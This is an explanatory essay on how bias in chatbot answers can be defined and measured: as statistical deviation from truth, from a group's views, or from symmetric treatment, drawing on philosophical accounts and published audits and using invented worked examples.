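# How bias in chatbot answers is defined: deviation from truth and from a group's views

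## Systematic error, random error and the standard of comparison

A chatbot is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that replies to written questions in ordinary language. Bias in its answers is a systematic departure from a stated standard, which means that over many tries the answers lean in one direction instead of missing on both sides. The standard of comparison is whatever the answers are compared with, such as official statistics or a survey of voters' opinions. The same answers can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, so two people can disagree about whether a chatbot is biased even if both have calculated correctly.

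Researchers often leave the standard unstated. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that only 34 explicitly defined the word without relying on mathematics. Of the remaining 155, 61 gave examples of biased behaviour instead of a definition.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. In the first stage of making one, called pretraining, developers feed the model examples (billions or trillions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) and adjust it until it predicts the next word well. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that after pretraining the model is still not much good at answering questions or following instructions.

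Post-training turns the model into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank two or more answers, and the model is trained to produce answers like those ranked higher. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that pass a check for correctness. Post-training can therefore use two standards, what raters prefer and what is correct. These usually agree, but where raters share a mistaken belief, their feedback can push the model towards it.

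Dartmouth's *Understanding How GenAI Works* describes what happens when someone types a question. The software combines the question with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and passes the whole text to the model. The model returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. It sometimes picks the most probable token, but often picks a less probable one. Because of this sampling, the same question normally gets slightly different answers.

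A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, but Anthropic warns that even at a temperature of zero, identical inputs may produce different outputs. Some models no longer let programmers change the setting. Anthropic states in its 2026 release notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a programmer sets it to anything other than the default. Anyone who wants to know how such a model answers a question has to ask it many times.

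A single chatbot answer is one draw from a spread of possible answers. If a chatbot says unemployment is 5% when it is really 4%, that is an error, but one reply cannot show whether it is also a bias. That depends on what the chatbot answers on other occasions.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians have exact terms for the two ways in which a set of answers can go wrong. Take a question with a numerical answer, and let the expected answer be the average over endlessly many repetitions of the question. Then:

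bias = expected answer − true value

Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average, so it measures how widely they scatter. The average squared error of the answers equals the square of the bias plus the variance.

*Bias (statistical)*, an entry in a forensic-science lexicon hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, defines bias as a systematic tendency for estimates to be above or below their true values, and adds that it can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. In a 2022 publication on AI, NIST contrasts bias with random error, which may distort any one result but "balances out on the average".

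In an invented example, true unemployment is 4.0%, and a group of voters believes, on average, that it is 5.0%. Someone asks two chatbots for the figure four times each. For simplicity, we treat each chatbot's four answers as all the answers it would ever give.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (%) | 3.0, 5.0, 3.5, 4.5 | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.0 |
| Average answer | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Variance | 0.625 | 0.005 |
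| Bias against the truth (4.0) | 0 | +1.0 |
| Bias against the voters' belief (5.0) | −1.0 | 0 |

Compared with the truth, A is unbiased and B is biased by one percentage point. The result reverses when the same answers are compared with the voters' belief, which B matches exactly and A falls short of by one point. The variance has only one row because it is calculated by comparing the answers with each other, which requires no outside standard.

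An unbiased chatbot can also give wrong answers. None of A's four answers is correct, and two are off by a full point. A user who asks A once may well get 5.0, the same figure B gives. Over many answers, A is still more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.625 compared with 1.005 for B. All of A's error is scatter, while almost all of B's is bias.

A single unlucky result can easily be mistaken for a bias. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) illustrates bias with a sample of people whose average height is 210 cm, drawn from a population that averages 170 cm. Strictly, one such sample shows only an error of 40 cm. The error is a bias if new samples keep coming out tall, which could happen if, as in another of her examples, the organisers pinned the sign-up sheet near the top of the notice board.

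Real tests therefore need more than four answers. When answers are as scattered as A's, the average of four is typically about 0.4 points away from the expected answer by chance, and the average of thirty is about 0.14 points away. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, collected at least thirty answers per question when they split the errors of several language models into bias and variance. For multiple-choice questions, they used the correct option as the target. For open-ended questions about AI safety, they had no target, so they could report how much the answers varied but not how biased they were.

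The same researchers gathered 320 answers to each of a set of hard science questions from one OpenAI model, o4-mini, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, but bias did not change. In the invented example, averaging more answers would bring A's average closer to the truth and B's closer to 5.0.

Something like B's behaviour occurs in practice. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) examines questions on which the majority of a model's repeated answers was wrong. The wrong answers were often concentrated on a single option instead of spread over the alternatives, so the paper cautions that further sampling from the same model may just repeat its mistake. The result does not show how common such questions are, since it covers only cases where the majority was wrong.

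Repeating one question also removes only one source of randomness. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, separates the randomness of token sampling from the effects of the prompt's wording, the choice of model and changes in a model over time. Asking the same question a thousand times averages out the sampling but not the effect of the wording, so a tester also has to try many phrasings. A gradual change in the model can look like noise even though it is a drift in one direction. Training adds some randomness too. In an experiment on human-like reasoning errors, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on the same data with three different random seeds got somewhat different bias scores, and that a stable pattern emerged only when the scores were averaged.

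Showing that a chatbot has a political lean requires asking it many different questions, each many times, because bias on one question is not enough. Suppose B overstates both unemployment and inflation by a point every time. Both errors make the economy look worse than it is, and a government's supporters would have grounds for complaint. If B instead understated inflation by a point, it would be just as biased on each question, but the two errors would not add up to an obvious lean for or against the government.

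### Deviation from a standard

The arithmetic leaves open which number to subtract. Danks and London (2017), two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, took up that problem in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*. People use "bias" sometimes as a description and sometimes as a reproach, they observed, and the mixture muddles debates about what to do. They went back to an older, neutral sense, in which bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard", and sorted biases by the type of standard:

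- A statistical bias is a deviation from a statistical standard, such as the true value in a population. B's extra percentage point is one.
- A moral bias is a deviation of a judgement from a moral norm.
- A legal bias is a deviation from a legal rule. In US law, as NIST summarises it, an employer might break such a rule by treating someone worse because of race or sex, or by applying a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harms one group.

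The same fact can count as a bias under one of these headings but not under another. When Danks and London wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States, which is a statistical bias relative to the whole population. It may also be a moral bias, but showing that requires a moral standard for who should have which jobs, and more facts than the percentage. Avoiding a moral bias can even involve introducing a statistical one. Danks and London imagine a program that helps to allocate healthcare, whose designers make it statistically biased by deliberately training it on figures describing a fairer population than the real one, so that it will be morally unbiased. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes an empirical reference, which comes from real-world data, from an ideal one, which people set as a target.

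On this view a bias need not be a fault. Danks and London call an accusation of bias on its own "uninformative", because it leaves out the standard, the size of the deviation and any reason to object to it. Their definition is looser than the statistical one in that a single stray judgement could count as a deviation. Later definitions for language models tend to rule out such one-off deviations. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), for example, counts a model as biased only if its answers to some set of questions differ from a reference distribution of answers in a structured and repeatable way. The philosopher Thomas Kelly likewise treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm.

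*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) objects that defining bias as deviation assumes a standard, even where no universal one exists. It discusses software that has to decide what counts as a real name. There is no neutral list of real names to deviate from, so the software's decisions reflect a position, and the useful question about removing bias becomes "according to whom and for whom?" The objection is good against anyone who treats a local standard as if it needed no defence. It is weaker against someone who names the standard openly, though naming it does not justify it. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) makes the related practical point that what looks like bias in one setting may be exactly what the designers intended in another.

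### Two complaints about a group's views

Many questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether a country should raise its retirement age, have no true value against which to measure error. Critics often compare answers to these questions with the opinions of a reference group, the people whose views serve as the standard. This comparison leads to two quite different complaints.

One meaning of bias is that a chatbot's answers depart from the views of a group they ought to represent. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German online questionnaire that scores how closely a person's views match each party's positions, and compared the results with the outcome of the Bundestag election. The models leaned towards left-wing parties, the larger ones most strongly. Calling this gap a defect assumes that a chatbot ought to resemble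 the electorate, which may be reasonable, but the questionnaire results can't establish it.

The other complaint is almost the opposite, that the answers reproduce one group's views as if they were everyone's. Danks and London give an example from outside politics. Engineers train a self-driving car only on the streets of Pittsburgh but plan to sell it across the United States. The car picks up Pittsburgh's driving customs. Because it fits that city so well, it is biased by the standard of the whole country, even though it may show no bias by Pittsburgh's.

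Adding a second invented group of voters to the unemployment example illustrates both complaints. This group is the same size as the first and believes on average that the rate is 2.0%, so the average across the whole electorate is 3.5%. B still matches the first group perfectly, which is a success for a critic who wants that group represented. To a voter in the second group, however, B is presenting the first group's belief as fact. Measured against the whole electorate, B is biased by +1.5 and A by +0.5, although A is unbiased against the truth. A developer who hears the first complaint will try to bring the answers closer to a group's views, while one who hears the second will move them away or have the chatbot make clear whose view it is giving. A close match with one group does not show which developer is right.

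A third common standard is equal treatment of opposing requests, which requires neither established facts nor an opinion survey. For example, a tester asks for the best case for a tax cut, then for the best case against it, and compares the quality of the help. Equal treatment is one way to pursue the wider aim of neutrality, which is disputed. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, while *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) contends that true neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable. The eight answers about unemployment don't show whether A or B treats opposing requests equally, because nobody asked either chatbot to argue for one side and then for the other.

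## Bias as a systematic departure from a norm

Danks and London's definition allows any deviation from a standard to count as a bias, which is far too broad. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, point out that it would include every crime, because a crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and an athlete's failed tryout for a team. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a stricter definition, on which bias involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". The norm must also be genuine, meaning that it is actually binding and more than a local custom.

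The word "systematic" fits the term's origin. In an excerpt from the book in Princeton Alumni Weekly, Kelly traces the modern uses of "bias" to the English sport of lawn bowling. Makers of the balls put lead in one side, so that a ball always curved off a straight path towards the same side.

### Norms, roles and like cases

A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) explains the definition with a criminal court, whose standard of correctness is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The court will sometimes fail because of poor evidence or an honest mistake, which need not involve bias. But if the judge thinks that defendants of one race are probably guilty, the failures form a pattern, and the judge is biased. The norm can also be about belief. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the example that people should believe what their evidence supports, a norm someone breaks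 by ignoring unwelcome facts.

Which norm applies can depend on a person's role. Kelly imagines Frieda, who is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime. Similarly, a campaign's chatbot for writing leaflets can consistently praise one candidate without departing from any norm for leaflets, but a general-purpose assistant that gave the same answers to undecided voters would be open to criticism.

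Kelly distinguishes two senses of "biased". In the pejorative sense, to call someone biased is to criticise them. In the non-pejorative sense, the word is only a description, as when someone calls a coin biased because it lands on heads more often than a fair coin would. Even in the pejorative sense, "biased" doesn't settle what a person ought to do. The review in Public Discourse gives the example of a basketball referee who is right to fix a match with biased calls because terrorists will otherwise murder his family.

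Kelly observes that most clear cases of bias violate a norm he calls symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. An admissions office violates symmetry if it rejects women with the same qualifications as the men it accepts, but not if it prefers better-qualified applicants, because qualifications are a relevant difference. Testers apply the same idea to chatbots when they send matched requests from opposing political sides. Kelly does not think that like cases must always be treated alike. In an old philosophical example, Buridan's ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and would starve if it refused to favour one.

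Waters and Honenberger define bias as any violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. They treat whether a bias is objectionable as a separate question, and give three reasons why it might be: it makes the system inaccurate, treats people unfairly, or breaks a rule of sound reasoning such as a law of probability.

### Systematic mistakes that favour nobody

A critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews tests Kelly's definition on another basketball referee. When a defender slides sideways into the path of the player with the ball and they collide, the foul is on the defender. This referee always calls it on the player with the ball, equally often for both teams. He departs from the rules systematically, so Kelly's definition counts him as biased, but the reviewer thinks he is simply incompetent. The incompetent referee in Kelly's book calls such collisions at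 random, so the definition correctly counts him as unbiased.

Two of Kelly's own examples cause the same difficulty. Few people would call someone biased for systematically making mistakes in long division or mispronouncing certain words.

Part of the trouble is that "systematic" can mean either that errors follow a rule or that they lean in one direction. Suppose a basketball referee sees twenty collisions between an attacker and a defender, ten with each team in possession, and wrongly penalises the attacker every time. His errors favour neither team, but they all favour defenders, and a coach whose team relies on driving at the basket might reasonably complain of bias. Errors in long division can also follow a rule with or without leaning in one direction. A pupil who always drops the remainder answers 3 to 17 ÷ 5, when the correct answer is 3.4, and never errs upwards. A statistician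 would call that a bias. A pupil who regularly swaps two digits also follows a rule, but gets answers that are too high on some sums and too low on others. Most of these counterexamples no longer count against the definition if it requires a bias to lean in a direction and the two ends of the scale to be named.

Kelly's own answer is that he is offering an explication, a term he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. An explication replaces a messy everyday concept with a cleaner one that is more useful in theory, and it may depart from ordinary usage "at the margins". The reviewer replies that someone who persistently commits a logical fallacy also comes out as biased, which is hardly marginal. This is a fair complaint against the bare definition, but symmetry gives Kelly a partial defence. On his view, a departure is a better example of bias the more the broken norm resembles a demand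 to treat like cases alike, so the long division case is at most a poor example.

Misleading evidence is a harder case. People once believed that the sun goes round the earth, and their evidence seemed to support it. On the reviewer's reading, Kelly has to call these people biased because their beliefs departed from a norm of accuracy. The reviewer thinks they obviously weren't biased. He suggests that accuracy is only what believers aim at, and that the norm they must follow is to fit their beliefs to their evidence, which these people did.

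### A chatbot that repeats an error in its training text

A chatbot can be in much the same position. Suppose that a battle took place in 1215, but almost every text in the chatbot's training data dates it to 1214, and the chatbot says 1214 every time. Suppose also that unemployment averaged 6% under each of two parties' governments, but the training text mostly gives 6% for the first party and 8% for the second, and the chatbot repeats those figures.

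| Standard of comparison | Battle dated a year too early | Unemployment overstated for one party |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Biased | Biased |
| What the training text supports | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Like treatment of the two parties | Unbiased | Biased |

The wrong date resembles the mistake in long division. The error is repeated, and it has a direction when measured in years, but it favours nobody, and most people would just call it wrong. In the unemployment example, the chatbot treats two equal records differently, which is what people usually mean by political bias. It reproduced its text equally faithfully in both cases, so faithful reproduction doesn't distinguish them.

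A chatbot's answers can be biased even if nobody is to blame for them. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is biased, even if its mechanism allows nothing else. People use a chatbot partly as they use a thermometer, to find something out, so accuracy is a reasonable standard for its answers whatever it learned from. The reviewer excuses the people who believed in a moving sun, but that excuse is about blame, and it applies to believers who could not have done better. It doesn't cover the chatbot's developers, who chose the text and could have checked the unemployment figures against official statistics.

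Kelly's account allows these separate verdicts because he holds that many kinds of thing can be biased and that none is more basic than the rest. A biased process can have an unbiased result. In an example from Public Discourse, a pollster questions a thousand people in one small Californian city that happens to match the whole United States perfectly. The reverse happens in the unemployment case, where an evenly applied training procedure passes on a lean that was already in the text.

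The comparison with a thermometer depends on a non-pejorative sense of "bias", and not everyone accepts that there is one. Kelly relies on the distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative senses in his defence against counterexamples and in his reply to scepticism about the external world. In that reply, he concedes that people are biased against the idea that, for example, all their experience is an illusion, but maintains that they know it to be false anyway. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues that the distinction fails in both places and concludes that the idea of a non-pejorative sense is suspect. In his response, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly denies that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

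Kelly seems to be right about coins, since it is hard to say what mistake a gambler makes in calling a bent coin biased. Berker's suspicion is more plausible in politics, where few readers will take the headline "ChatGPT is biased" as a neutral remark about a measurement. If Berker is right, anyone who writes that headline has accused the chatbot of breaking a norm and needs to defend the norm as well as the figures.

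### Bias as what settles an open question

A rival theory, the functional account, defines a bias as whatever steers a reasoner to one of the many hypotheses that fit the same observations. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 8 continue with 16 if each number doubles the one before, but with 14 if they follow the formula n² − n + 2. Both rules fit the three numbers, so someone who answers 16 must be relying on something besides the evidence, perhaps a preference for simple rules. Any finite set of observations fits endlessly many hypotheses, which philosophers call underdetermination.

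Johnson, who defends this account, illustrates it with eyesight. A shaded circle on a flat page can look like a bump or a hollow, and the light reaching the eye is compatible with both. People see a bump when the top is lighter, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above, as it usually does on land. A deep-sea creature whose light came from below would do better with the opposite assumption, and would see the same circle as a hollow.

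In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) argues that people could not acquire knowledge without such biases. Children master their language by about the age of four, although what they hear is compatible with many different grammars. On Noam Chomsky's theory, they can do this because an inborn structure rules out most of those grammars. Programs that learn from data need something similar. Johnson cites the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that an algorithm cannot generalise to new cases without an inductive bias, a set of assumptions about those cases.

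On this view a bias may be good or bad. Antony holds that bad biases are bad because they operate in the wrong setting. In her example, using a bent coin is harmless in a magic show but dishonest in a bet against people who think the coin is fair.

The account also groups together cases that differ internally. Johnson imagines three evaluators who turn down Mary's application to study mathematics. The first believes that women are worse at abstract thinking and has written books arguing this. The second sincerely professes equality but somehow finds Mary unsuitable. The third is a program that learned from data on past students, and most of the successful students were men. All three get from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, so they share a bias, although only the first could report it if asked. A chatbot's statement that it holds no political opinions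 is therefore weak evidence that its answers are unbiased.

If every learner has biases in this sense, every chatbot has them too. The account implies that a chatbot must make some assumptions that go beyond its evidence, such as a preference for simple patterns, but not that any of them favour a political side. Someone who defends a slanted answer by saying that all models are biased has switched from the functional meaning of "bias" to the political one.

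Kelly objects in *In Defense of Bias* that underdetermination isn't the best explanation of many typical cases of bias. A judge who acquits a friend despite conclusive evidence of guilt would be such a case, since the evidence settled the question. The functional account better explains how a chatbot comes to lean one way when its training text is thin or mixed. Kelly's account is more useful for complaints about the chatbot's answers, because the people complaining think it got something wrong.

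### Why each side finds the other biased

Suppose a woman believes that crime rose in each of the last ten years, and a chatbot repeats official figures showing that it fell in eight of them. From her point of view, the chatbot has made eight mistakes, all of which make crime look less serious than it is. That is a systematic departure from the truth as she understands it, so she has reason to call the chatbot biased even if she knows nothing about how it was built. Someone who trusts the figures will think she is biased.

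Kelly calls attributions of bias perspectival because what people think about a topic constrains which sources on it they can regard as unbiased. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, he uses this idea to explain why accusations of bias so often provoke counter-accusations, and why people tend to see those who share their views as less biased than those who don't. The reviewer in Public Discourse, who opposes abortion, recalls a colleague wondering how he could teach the subject fairly. When he asked whether a teacher who supported abortion rights would puzzle her just as much, she said that was different.

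Introspection is not much help in detecting one's own biases, because people who check their beliefs against their own picture of the facts will find that the two agree. Kelly argues that not even God could have made people who reliably detect their own biases this way. The argument seems to apply to a chatbot that checks its own work. If its training text wrongly put unemployment at 8%, it may see no error in an answer of 8%.

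This undermines some disputes about chatbot bias more than others. When people disagree with a chatbot about facts, calling it biased adds little to the disagreement. A poll in which one party's voters call a chatbot biased may show only that they disagree with its answers, and it cannot show who is right. Bias is still not a matter of opinion, because the norms in Kelly's account are objective, and crime either rose or fell in those years. If the official figures are correct, the woman's charge of bias is false, though understandable.

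Evidence that does not depend on her view of crime would strengthen her charge. She might find that the chatbot also errs in the same direction on figures that both sides accept, or that its developer told it to play crime down. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that without such independent grounds, each side has as much reason as the other to allege bias, and perhaps both should become less confident. Kelly replies that the side that is in fact unbiased is generally in a stronger position to hold its ground. The reviewer answers with the example of a man who has an inborn sense of north but no evidence that he has it. He points north every time he is blindfolded and spun round, but he is no more rational in trusting his sense of direction than someone who guesses.

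The reviewer has the stronger case about public argument, because being right gives the other side no reason to agree. Kelly is probably right about what happens to people over time. He suspects that people with accurate views at the start will judge their sources well and learn more, while those with biased views will distrust the sources that could have corrected them. If so, an accurate chatbot would be least persuasive to the users who most need correcting.

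A test of symmetry avoids part of the problem. Two people who disagree about crime can still agree that a chatbot should write a speech for longer prison sentences as carefully as a speech against them, and they can check whether it does. But they must first agree that the two requests are alike.

### The wording of technical standards

Official definitions of bias differ on the same points as the philosophers' definitions. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines bias statistically, as an effect that deprives a result "of representativeness by systematically distorting it". It also quotes ISO, the international standards organisation, which defines bias more generally as "the degree to which a reference value deviates from ...". Read literally, ISO's definition puts the fault in the value used for comparison, so official crime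 figures could be biased, and so could a chatbot that matched them exactly. NIST takes both definitions to mean that an AI system is biased when it is systematically inaccurate, but adds that this statistical view does not capture the full range of risks.

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) instead defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison to others. This is close to Kelly's symmetry, but it doesn't require the cases to be alike. A spam filter is therefore biased, because it treats advertisements differently from personal letters, as it is designed to do. A chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong date for a battle is not biased under this definition, although the error would count as bias on NIST's reading if it were part of a pattern.

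Neither wording specifies which standard a chatbot should meet. In *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024) argue that choosing real-world statistics over an ideal as the standard is itself a value judgement, because it assumes that reproducing the status quo is desirable.

*AMBEDKAR*, a 2025 paper, defines bias as a repeatable difference from a reference distribution. The definition does not specify the reference, so the paper's test has to supply one. The researchers took sentences from Indian news articles, blanked out the names of castes and religions, and asked models to restore them. The bias score is the percentage of names that a model restores correctly. In the paper's example, a community in Uttar Pradesh protests against a cut in job quotas. A model that correctly fills the gap with "Dalit" scores 100% for bias, and one that answers "Muslim" scores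 0%. The test's norm is therefore that a model should not link identity to context, even where the link is accurate.

To reduce the score, the researchers applied a version of symmetry. A second model compares how probable a word is in the original sentence and in an altered one, for instance with "privileged" in place of "discriminated", and penalises words whose probability changes. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

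D = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the probabilities in the two versions, M is their average, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If only two caste names were possible, and the first had a probability of 80% in one version and 20% in the other, D would be about 0.19 (using natural logarithms). D would be zero if the probabilities did not change. With the full method, the average share of names restored correctly fell from 75% to 24% for religion and from 54% to 15% for caste. By the paper's standard, this is a large reduction in bias, but it also means the models became worse at filling in the missing word.

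## Deviation from truth

A chatbot deviates from the truth, in the sense relevant to bias, when its errors of fact lean one way. For political questions, a simple measure is:

net lean = (errors that help the left − errors that help the right) ÷ number of questions

In an invented example, chatbots C and D each answer 100 factual questions about politics and get 20 wrong.

| | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
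|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Errors that help the left | 10 | 18 |
| Errors that help the right | 10 | 2 |
| Net lean to the left | 0 | 0.16 |

Error rates alone don't distinguish C from D, but D's 18-to-2 split is unlikely to be luck. If each error were equally likely to help either side, a split at least that uneven would occur in about four of every 10,000 tests. A split of at least 13 to 7 would occur in about a quarter of tests, so it would be weak evidence of bias.

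A lean is also different from hallucination, in which a chatbot makes up something that its sources don't support, such as a court ruling that never happened. C's errors might all be hallucinations and still help both sides equally, while D might have copied all of its errors from old web pages. A lean also differs from poor calibration, which is a mismatch between a chatbot's stated confidence and how often it is right. If C and D both give 80% as their confidence in every answer, both are perfectly calibrated even though D leans.

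For numerical answers, testers can calculate the statistical bias instead of counting errors, so that an error of ten percentage points counts for more than one of 0.1. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) did this for social networks generated by language models, comparing people's exposure to each US party with what survey respondents reported. Three of the models overestimated Democratic voters' exposure to Democrats and underestimated Republican voters' exposure to Democrats. Such errors partly cancel when averaged over all voters, even though they consistently make the two groups look further apart than they are.

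### How the choice of questions creates or hides a lean

Suppose each question in the invented test comes with a popular falsehood that a chatbot might repeat. C repeats 20% of these falsehoods, whichever side they help. D repeats 36% of those that help the left and 4% of those that help the right. With 50 falsehoods of each kind, this gives the results above. Other mixtures give very different ones (the fractions are averages over many tests):

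| Falsehoods in the test | C's errors, left to right | C's net lean | D's errors, left to right | D's net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 help the left, 50 the right | 10 to 10 | 0 | 18 to 2 | 0.16 |
| 90 help the left, 10 the right | 18 to 2 | 0.16 | 32.4 to 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 10 help the left, 90 the right | 2 to 18 | −0.16 | 3.6 to 3.6 | 0 |

When 90 of the falsehoods help the left, C gets the same score that made D look biased. When 90 help the right, D no longer appears to lean, and it looks more accurate than C, with about 7 errors instead of 20. A tester can avoid this by reporting a separate error rate for each kind of falsehood, because D's rates of 36% and 4% stay the same whatever the mixture. Separate rates don't correct for differences in difficulty, though. If the falsehoods that help the left are more plausible, a chatbot with no preference will repeat more of them.

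Real tests are often one-sided on purpose. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a July 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Ten leading models repeated narratives from a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time. This figure measures how poorly the models resisted Russian propaganda, but not whether they would have resisted another government's propaganda any better. NewsGuard also uses leading questions and prompts written as a propagandist might write them. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, it defends these as a test of the conditions where the stakes are highest. That is reasonable, but it means the failure rate doesn't describe ordinary use.

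The same limit applies to part of *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. The researchers asked six models misleading questions about US elections, mostly on themes such as noncitizen voting and postal ballot fraud. No model affirmed the misleading claims more than 4% of the time. Since 2020 the American right has made most such claims, so a chatbot that affirmed only the left's false claims would have done well on this test.

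### What stands in for the truth

Testers can't compare an answer with the truth directly, so they compare it with a reference they trust. If the reference is wrong, its error enters the result:

measured error = (answer − truth) − (reference − truth)

If the official unemployment rate is half a percentage point too low, a chatbot that gives the true rate will appear to overstate unemployment by the same amount.

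Official sources are most reliable on matters that officials decide. A state's deadline for registering to vote is set by law, so de la Fuente and colleagues were right to check answers against the websites of election authorities. A government is a less reliable judge of its own policies. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, a tester asked Microsoft's Copilot how President Trump had calculated his tariffs. Copilot answered that the tariffs were equivalent to those of America's trading partners. The journalist who checked the answer objected that this was the White House's explanation and that several economists had refuted it. The answer would have counted as correct if it had been checked against White House statements.

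Expert consensus is another common reference. Forum AI, a company that audits chatbots, recruited former officials, economists and journalists from both US parties to define good answers. The company then adjusted its graders, language models that score other models' answers, until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time, according to its *Introducing NewsBench*. A panel from both parties protects against a partisan lean but not against a mistake both share. The remaining disagreements between the graders and the experts could also lean one way.

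Fact-checkers can introduce a lean through the claims they choose to check, even if every verdict is right. If they mostly check one party's claims, a test built from their verdicts will be as lopsided as the invented test with 90 falsehoods on one side. Chatbots may also use the same fact-checkers as sources. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) restricted AI fact-checkers to particular web sources and found that accuracy depended partly on those sources and that a fact-checking site helped. If such a site also supplies the answer key, a chatbot can score well by repeating the site's mistakes.

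In many audits, the reference answer comes from a news article. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, includes a question about India's share of the world's merchant mariners. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while an English-language industry site gave the more widely published 10–12%. A model that answered 10% was marked wrong. The answer may have been wrong, but the score shows only that it differed from the article. Stanford HAI found milder versions of this pattern in most non-English regions, so models that disagree with the reference article may tend to give figures published in English.

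Even professional judges differ in how they rate accuracy. In the EBU study, journalists at one broadcaster found significant accuracy problems in 8% of answers, and those at another in 40%. The EBU thinks differences in how the journalists applied the rating scale probably explain some of the gap.

### True sentences that mislead

An answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. When a Belgian broadcaster in the EBU study asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Its source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25. ChatGPT's answer suggests a share of 11%, but the share among the events studied was 86%. The word "analysed" makes ChatGPT's sentence strictly false, but without that word the sentence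 would be true and just as misleading.

Checking an answer sentence by sentence will miss such cases. A better method is to compare what a reasonable reader would come to believe with the truth. By that test, ChatGPT's answer has a large error that makes climate change look less harmful than the evidence suggests.

De la Fuente and colleagues applied a practical version of this idea by marking a correct answer as incomplete if a voter who relied on it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. In English, 16% of answers to ordinary voting questions were incomplete or unclear, while 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The rule works because voters have a definite purpose, casting a valid vote, that determines which omissions matter.

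When someone asks whether a government has managed the economy well, the question doesn't include a purpose that a checker could use to decide which facts matter. Suppose ten facts are relevant, five of them flattering to the government, and a chatbot usually mentions four of the flattering ones and one of the others. This looks like bias by omission only if the ten facts matter about equally. Well-informed people may disagree about whether they do, because it is a matter of judgement.

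The Washington Post classified each answer by whether it gave a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both, so it didn't have to weigh facts. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that OpenAI's chatbot gave only a left-leaning argument on 80% of questions and only a right-leaning one on 3%. Anthropic's Claude gave only a left-leaning argument on 43% and both sides on the rest. The Post had asked for 30-word answers, which leave little room for a second argument. The limit may explain why so many answers were one-sided, but not why they nearly always favored the left. An answer that omits one side's argument also doesn't necessarily omit a fact.

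### Incomplete evidence and questions of value

Sometimes nobody knows the true answer when a chatbot responds. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Google's Gemini told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the toll could exceed 10,000 according to the Survey's initial estimate, but left out the probability. Judging this answer by the eventual death toll would be unfair. The EBU told its journalists to judge each answer by the facts as of the day the chatbot gave it.

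In such cases, a chatbot's answer is judged against how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. The error is the gap between that support and the confidence the chatbot conveys. (By the same standard, people who believe the sun moves because their evidence is misleading are unbiased.) The chatbot leans toward one side if the gap depends on whom a claim helps. For instance, the evidence might give a 35% probability to each of two allegations, one against each party, while a chatbot calls one "likely" and the other "unproven".

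Deviation from truth is undefined, not zero, on pure questions of value. If a tester added 100 such questions to D's test and marked every answer as free of error, D's net lean would fall from 0.16 to 0.08 even though D had not changed. The tester therefore has to leave questions of value out of the count or judge them by another standard.

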